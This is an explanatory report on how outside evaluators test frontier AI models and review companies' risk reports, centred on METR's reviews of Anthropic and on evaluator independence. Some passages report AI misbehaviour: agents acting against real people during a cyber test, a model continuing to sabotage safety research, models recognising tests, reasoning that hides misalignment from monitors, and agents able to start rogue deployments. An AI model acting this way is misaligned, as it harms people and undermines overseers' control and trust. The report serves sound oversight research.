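The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. No model had completed it before. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

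Anthropic did not control the tasks or scoring in this test. The result is easy to understand and has two baselines, the human hours and the earlier model. Averaging the steps is more informative than counting completed attacks, which would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that never got past the first step.

About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had the same true success rate of about 45 percent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The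 success in the second simulation makes a real improvement much more plausible.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The simulated attack measures what a model can do alone. For biological weapons, the more pressing question is often how much a model helps a person, which researchers call uplift. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare their work.

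*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use AI models from mid-2025 and one that had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

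Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore counts against a very large benefit for novices but is compatible with either a slight disadvantage or a doubling of success.

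Unlike cheaper methods, the trial doesn't rely on people to judge how much a tool has helped them, which they do poorly. In Anthropic's biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Hong and colleagues didn't need to ask this because they could watch people work without AI. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, which METR suspects is an overestimate.

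But trials are slow. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, companies had already released newer models, and the results provide little evidence about the models of December 2026. Novices may also have become better at using AI since then.

### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

Taking over a simulated network shows that a model is capable of it, but a failure may only mean that the testers set up the test poorly, or that the model refused or held back. Opus 4.6 failed to complete the 32-step attack in any of its ten attempts, but *How good is Mythos?* reports that it finished 28 steps in the best one. It would have been risky to conclude that Opus 4.6 posed no danger to such a network, since a person might have helped it with the last four steps.

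The earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical models, 200 of them dangerous, also illustrates the difference. Suppose a test detects 60 percent of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 2 percent of the others.

| Result of the test | Dangerous models | Other models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a danger | 120 | 16 | 120 / 136 = 88% |
| Finds nothing | 80 | 784 | 80 / 864 = 9% |

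A finding raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to 88 percent, while finding nothing lowers it only to 9 percent. If better elicitation allows the test to detect 95 percent of the dangerous models, it misses only 10 of them, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous falls to about 1 percent (10 / 794). The value of a reassuring result therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to find something worse, and readers can learn little from a report that omits this effort.

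Tests can also overstate danger. An attack that succeeds in a simulation might fail against a real company, whose staff may notice the intruder and respond. But a false alarm usually leads to more tests or unnecessary safeguards, whereas a missed danger may lead to the release of a dangerous model.

### Limits of current tests, and what testers can do about them

Outside testers get little time. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. It had the same amount of time with Claude Opus 5.5, which it tested on five tasks (METR, 2026). That is too short to observe a project lasting several weeks. METR can learn from the company's longer experience through questionnaires and interviews, but it then has to rely on what the company says. Companies could also grant access earlier, and evaluators could continue testing after the release, although the company will already have decided to release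 the model by then.

Anthropic says that eliciting the most scientific help from a model remains "challenging and error-prone" even for expert researchers familiar with such models. An evaluator can at least show how much effort affects the results. AISI plots scores on its simulated attack against the number of tokens the model may use, so readers can see whether the model was still improving when it reached the limit. If it was, the final score is a lower bound on its ability.

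Strong elicitation can be dangerous. UK AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of the paused tests around the start of October. Without the internet, a test is safer but may understate what an attacker could do. Evaluators can replace parts of the internet with copies, but that takes work and may make the test look artificial.

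Many older tests have become too easy, and a test cannot show how capable a model is if the model passes nearly every task. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities, as had happened earlier with Mythos Preview. METR estimated that the task length at which Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours of human work, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes abilities in AI research as getting harder to measure.

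Harder tasks would help, but testers have to build them and have people attempt them to provide a baseline. In the meantime, if no test can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a company can assume that it has. Anthropic does this for non-novel biological and chemical weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic applied the safeguards without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response to a saturated test, provided that the safeguards work. It can't be used for every danger, because at the highest thresholds the precaution may be not to release the model.

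The tested model may also differ from the one people later use. Anthropic's biology experts mostly worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence in the results. METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 were nearly seven weeks old when the model was released, and METR's later assessment refers to the version it tested as "Model 3 Early". Repeating every test on the final version would take too long, but an evaluator could rerun the few whose results came closest to a threshold. If those scores have changed, the other tests need repeating too.

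Finally, a model may behave differently because it suspects a test, which matters most for claims about behavior. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. UK AISI has also tested whether models placed partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research will continue it. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, but UK AISI advises caution, partly because models increasingly recognize tests. A score of zero could therefore come from a trustworthy model or from one that recognized the test.

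When a model suspects it is being tested, the effect on its behavior matters more than how often the suspicion arises. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the Mythos 5.2 system card for offering little or no estimate of this effect. Using the model's internals, Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, but the card left largely unclear whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Researchers could estimate this by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and rerunning the test, or by making the test harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

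The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring renewed authorization as evidence comes in. Monitoring real use avoids the artificiality of tests and gives rare failures time to appear, but outsiders can learn from it only if the company shares its records.

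## Outside review of a company's risk report

A reviewer examines a company's argument that a risk is low, whereas a tester examines the model itself. The reviewer starts from the company's conclusion and examines the claims that support it and the evidence for each claim. Much of the evidence is secret, so a reviewer has to read the private version of the report and question the people who wrote it to be useful. A reviewer can also use months of internal records that no tester could reproduce in ten days with a model.

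### How a reviewer takes an argument apart

A test can show that a model does something the company thought it couldn't do, but a reviewer can also find, without running the model, that the company's evidence doesn't support its conclusion even if all of it is true. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, citing as support how easily people could trick it with malicious instructions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects that this is barely any evidence about how well the model handles complex work.

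For each major claim, METR asks whether the company has explained its evidence clearly and supplied what it easily could, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It then rates each problem by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one makes a claim less certain without affecting the conclusion, and a critical one is likely to affect the conclusion.

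It is harder to find what a company has left out. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind METR's judgment and asked the company to confirm them. It also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, how much its training might have taught the model to hide its reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Without such questions a company can just stay silent, but an employee who answers one falsely has told a lie that someone may later expose. METR could publish its checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

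### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can both approve a report after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access and scope | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says | Limited non-public information, mainly about a particular system | Yes, the peak of current practice |
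| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says | More non-public information, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal a material deception | Enough to rule out such a deception | No |

Suppose a company claims it finished its safety tests before releasing a model. An auditor who relies heavily on the company might accept a manager's statement. An auditor with more access could compare the dated test records with the release log and interview the testers separately. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to show that nobody had forged the records or kept a second set, and no one yet knows how to do that reliably across a whole AI company.

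The access Brundage and colleagues have in mind includes model internals, training processes, the division of computing power between projects, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarize material that the auditors are not allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and want companies to take part in early trials of the two highest levels.

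They also want audit findings, like a company's own claims, to expire when the conditions they were based on change, which can happen within days. A company that replaces its monitoring system a week after a favorable review shouldn't be able to keep citing that review.

After the 2025 review, METR said that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game them. Its reviews take a lot on trust, so they are much better at finding weak reasoning in an honest report than at detecting a dishonest one.

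### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, together with an internal review and one by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, deliberately do poor safety research, hide back doors in code or poison the training data of its successors.

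The report covered nine such routes to disaster and rested on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks; it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them; and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that a model might act on a misaligned thought without writing it down. Tests that search a model's reasoning for suspicious passages would miss this "instinctual" misalignment. The objection slightly reduced METR's confidence, but METR still considered the risk low because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

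The review improved the report before the public saw it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than the net drop of 11. But people who read only the finished report get a better impression of Anthropic's reasoning than the first draft deserved. In 2026, METR reviewed both the original and revised versions of two Anthropic reports and advised readers to rely on its reviews of the originals.

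METR also checked what Anthropic had removed from the public version. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one. They covered how Anthropic trains its models, how it filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR thought they struck a reasonable balance between secrecy and openness. Only a few mattered to METR's judgment, including an estimate of effective compute, which is the computing power needed to produce the same model with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate helped METR rule out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared the estimate with METR, though the number itself stayed redacted.

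### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

Two reviews from early 2026 concern Claude Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic again argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had made the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests for misbehavior, less reliable. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

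METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey this small, a single "yes" could change how a reader interprets the result.

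A bigger flaw in the argument was that Anthropic asked whether AI could fully automate research, but overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before then. A better survey would not have fixed this, because the question was too narrow.

METR said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. In the sabotage review, METR's confidence also came partly from the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

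This is a sensible way to judge Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have used those weeks of experience when it decided to release the model. For a model capable of causing a catastrophe, such evidence might come too late. The argument's inadequacy was therefore a serious finding, even though its conclusion was probably right.

The February review also shows that a company can leave evidence out of a risk report without a redaction to alert readers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

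A review covers only the sections that the reviewer examines. METR's review concerned automated research, so it did not check the February report's verdict about biological risk. Anthropic later lowered that verdict after finding that its filters had been off for contractors, The Next Web reported.

### A factor of not quite two

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report with very different access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the section on automated research, METR could also use the extensive internal data it was gathering for a separate study of how fast the company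 was progressing.

By then Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the condition about dramatically faster progress has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must plausibly be due to AI automating the work rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

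Anthropic acknowledged in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was less definite in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

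METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, meaning the recent rate of progress was 1.97 times an earlier rate. At 1.97, progress that used to take a year takes about six months and three days, compared with six months at 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

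The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it stated only which side of the threshold the company was on and left out that the estimate was very close to it. Anthropic did disclose some doubt. SiliconANGLE reported that the company said it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Someone who had read both versions of the report could see at once how close the central estimate was, but a reader of the public version alone could not.

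METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because the threshold is supposed to trigger a response before the danger becomes high. A company that waits until it is certain before giving the warning loses the time the threshold was meant to provide.

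Preparing material for a reviewer can also expose mistakes. This is how Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in that occurred during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

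### METR's estimate of AI-accelerated research

For its larger study, METR estimated for itself how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa reports that METR also saw scores for models Anthropic had not released, but neither requested nor received permission to try those models.

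The records included the dates on which models became available to most employees. Outsiders who look only at public releases can miss months of progress, because a model may already be helping to build its successor before its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9. They also made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a one-time jump.

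METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared the rise in scores from March 2024 to October 2025 with the rise since then.

| Basis of the estimate | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
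| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using other evidence as well | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval understates the total uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, but they give estimates ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

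Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive than it is. Most of the METR team still settled on a doubling, but only for well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

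METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace had doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said AI let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

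In informal Slack polls, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, tried to check whether a twelvefold speedup could be consistent with overall progress only doubling.

Cotra notes that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these two inputs equal weight, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement without more computing power takes nine times as much labor, because the square root of nine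 is three. Under a range of assumptions, she gets a factor of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The calculation shows that the two numbers could both be correct, but it is weak evidence that either one is, since other reasonable assumptions would give quite different results.

### What Anthropic kept from the public

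METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had secured the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and a table in its report lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

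The evidence would not have settled the matter even if everyone could read it. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers. They have to trust METR's judgment in weighing evidence that reasonable experts might interpret differently, whereas with one decisive measurement they would only have to trust that METR had read it correctly. METR itself thought that readers had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

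There is some reason to trust the result. The report gives the alternative estimates, including unwelcome ones such as 1.1, and discloses that the team was not unanimous. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. These reasons do not replace a review by a second expert team with access to the same material, which could show how much the result depends on METR's own judgment.

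Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation does not suggest a bad result, but Anthropic's claims about that division remain unverified.

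Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety framework, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. As Brinsa recounts, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

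The second reason deserves some weight, because a method for speeding up AI research could itself increase the risk. That is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but they could still be shared with a second reviewer or a government body bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he urges Congress to obtain the full version.

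### Anthropic declares its threshold met

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR published its study on 5 November. The next day, Cotra argued from METR's findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal liability. Anthropic based its claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Under its policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without agreeing that its July models had crossed it.

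Benchmarks alone could hardly have settled that disagreement, because some plausible estimates are above two and others are below it. The two companies' baselines also differ. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's figure would overstate the acceleration, as the policy defines it, if that period included a slow stretch, and understate it if AI was already speeding up research in 2025.

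It is also unclear from the dates how much METR influenced the decision. Anthropic was already close to declaring the threshold met before the study came out, but by then METR had spent eleven weeks asking Anthropic's staff about this question. The public's gain is clearer. In August it had a sentence saying that the factor was not yet two, and by mid-November it also had an outside estimate, a range of alternatives and a formal statement from the company.

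### One assessment of four companies

When a reviewer follows a company's argument, the company still chooses the question it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead assessed all four companies on the same question, which was whether AI agents used inside them could start a rogue deployment, meaning that the agents would run without the company's knowledge or control.

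METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and examined non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. It organized the findings by means, motive and opportunity. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's own posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

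The main conclusion of METR's report was that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), URIBurner's summary of the report, adds that METR left out subtler ways AI might undermine human control.

### Companies that invite no review

All of these reviews depended on a company's consent. Five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, including xAI and DeepSeek, did not take part in the four-company pilot. METR's findings can't replace a review of those companies, which may have better or worse safeguards than the participants. The estimate of a doubled pace can't be assumed to apply to them either, because it is based on Anthropic's internal records.

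Even a company that welcomes reviewers may not have all its claims reviewed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report by the time it was published.

The lack of an outside review is only weak evidence that a company's risk report is unsound when few companies invite reviewers, but it can become stronger evidence as reviews become more common. Suppose that ten companies publish risk reports and five of the reports are unsound. If only one company invites a reviewer, and its report is sound, five of the other nine reports are unsound. The lack of a review then raises the chance that a report is unsound from 50 to 56 percent. If six companies invite reviewers, four with sound reports and two with unsound ones, three of the other four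 reports are unsound, and the chance rises to 75 percent.

Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. Anthropic let METR see the private material and publish its criticism, so anyone can read that Anthropic miscounted a survey answer and chose a reassuring phrase for a figure of 1.97. A company that made the same mistakes but showed its reports to nobody would not face this criticism.

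## Who chooses, pays and can restrict the evaluator

A company that invites outside evaluators usually picks them, decides what they may see and negotiates what they may publish. Under those conditions, even an honest evaluator can write a report that is more favorable to the company than the evidence warrants. An evaluator can also be independent in some ways but not others. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but can't do much of its work unless they give it access.

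### How an honest report gets bent

The choice of evaluator matters most when competent people disagree. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's progress gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. If five evaluators each preferred a different method and would arrive at 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.8, a company that had read their earlier work could hire the one who would arrive at 1.2. The company would get a low number without asking for it, from an evaluator who sincerely believed it.

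An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a reason to want to be hired again. Even if this doesn't change any measurement, it can affect how long the evaluator keeps looking after a reassuring result, or whether it counts an ambiguous transcript as misbehavior.

The scope of the work determines which problems an evaluator can find. If Anthropic had asked a tester in early 2026 to attack the biology filters on its public products, the tester could have reported on them accurately without learning that the filters were off for contractors.

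A company that can end an evaluator's access has influence over the evaluator even if it never threatens to end it. METR acknowledges that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its four-company pilot in early 2026. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Each of these choices is reasonable, but all of them favor the companies.

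METR also let companies leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company joined and left. Suppose ten companies join a pilot with this rule, three have serious weaknesses, and two of those three leave after reading their private reports. The public report then covers eight companies, and the share with serious weaknesses drops from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, even though everything in the report is true.

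A company that is allowed to edit the evaluator's report can keep the conclusion but remove the examples that would make readers take it seriously. During the pilot, companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims. METR told readers only about the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can say. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid blanket statements about them except in official communications. Companies would be unlikely to share confidential information with evaluators who discussed it freely, but these rules also keep some of the best-informed outsiders from correcting a misleading public impression.

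Personal ties can influence an evaluation even without a contract, because people tend to give their friends the benefit of the doubt. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that wants AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Some of the same people sit on the boards of several member organizations, and many members have links to AI companies or to charities in the effective altruism movement. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

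The Forum has its own standard for independence, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could therefore receive a lucrative job offer from a company while evaluating it and still pass the check. Better disclosure rules could close most of these gaps, but evaluators would still want to be invited back as long as the company chooses whom to invite.

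### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies lose these powers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The regulator certified the auditors, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

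The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left the old system in place for about half the plants. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

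Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant complies and the reading still looks plausible. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they too reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't their customer. The difference therefore can't simply come from honest firms ending up in one group.

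The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Once the regulator could see which plants were far above the limit, those plants had a reason to pollute less.

The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so nobody knows what any one change would have achieved alone. The size of the effect doesn't transfer to AI. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two teams reading the same AI transcripts may honestly disagree. Gujarat's auditors were also reporting false numbers on a large scale, and there may be less dishonesty to correct among AI evaluators. But the experiment shows that certification and rotation can fail badly when the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

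### What changed after Enron

American financial auditors had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year.

Companies still pay their auditors under the Act, but a committee of independent directors, rather than management, now hires and oversees them. An auditor can't sell many kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the lead partner must step down from the audit after five years. If a company hires someone from the auditor's team as chief executive or finance chief without waiting a year, the audit firm can no longer audit it.

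The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. Audit firms must register with the board, which sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and can fine or bar them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects for money. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified public accountants, which keeps the profession from holding a majority.

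In 2023 inspectors concluded that in 46 percent of the audits they examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share is probably lower across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. The board has also had trouble with former staff hired by the accounting firm KPMG. The firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct.

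Several of these rules would work for AI without much change. Independent directors, or in Anthropic's case the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could choose the evaluator. A firm that helps build a company's safeguards could leave evaluating them to someone else. An outside body could inspect the evaluators' files and publish what it finds. The standards are harder to copy, because PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed rules on what counts as sufficient evidence, and AI evaluators don't have such rules yet.

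### METR's terms before and after October 2026

The terms can vary widely even for one evaluator. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that nobody should consider this work an audit and that it had not provided meaningful oversight. Since then, METR has gained more freedom to publish, though unevenly.

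| Engagement | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Keep all findings inside the company | Nothing, as of right |
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Leave silently before approving the use of its information; redact any non-public information about itself | Its conclusions, without company approval, and any redactions it thought highly relevant |
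| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, published 20 October 2026 | Veto publication or remove any part | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
| Study of Anthropic's research pace, published 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced 15 October 2026 | Require redactions in set categories, with the final say on what belongs in them | What access it really got, and whether it thinks a redaction was justified |

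METR agreed to do the October review under the old terms, although it came out after Anthropic had announced the new ones. Anthropic could still have blocked the review (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*), but it did not use its veto. Even so, an evaluator who knows about a veto may soften a draft to avoid provoking one, and readers would not know.

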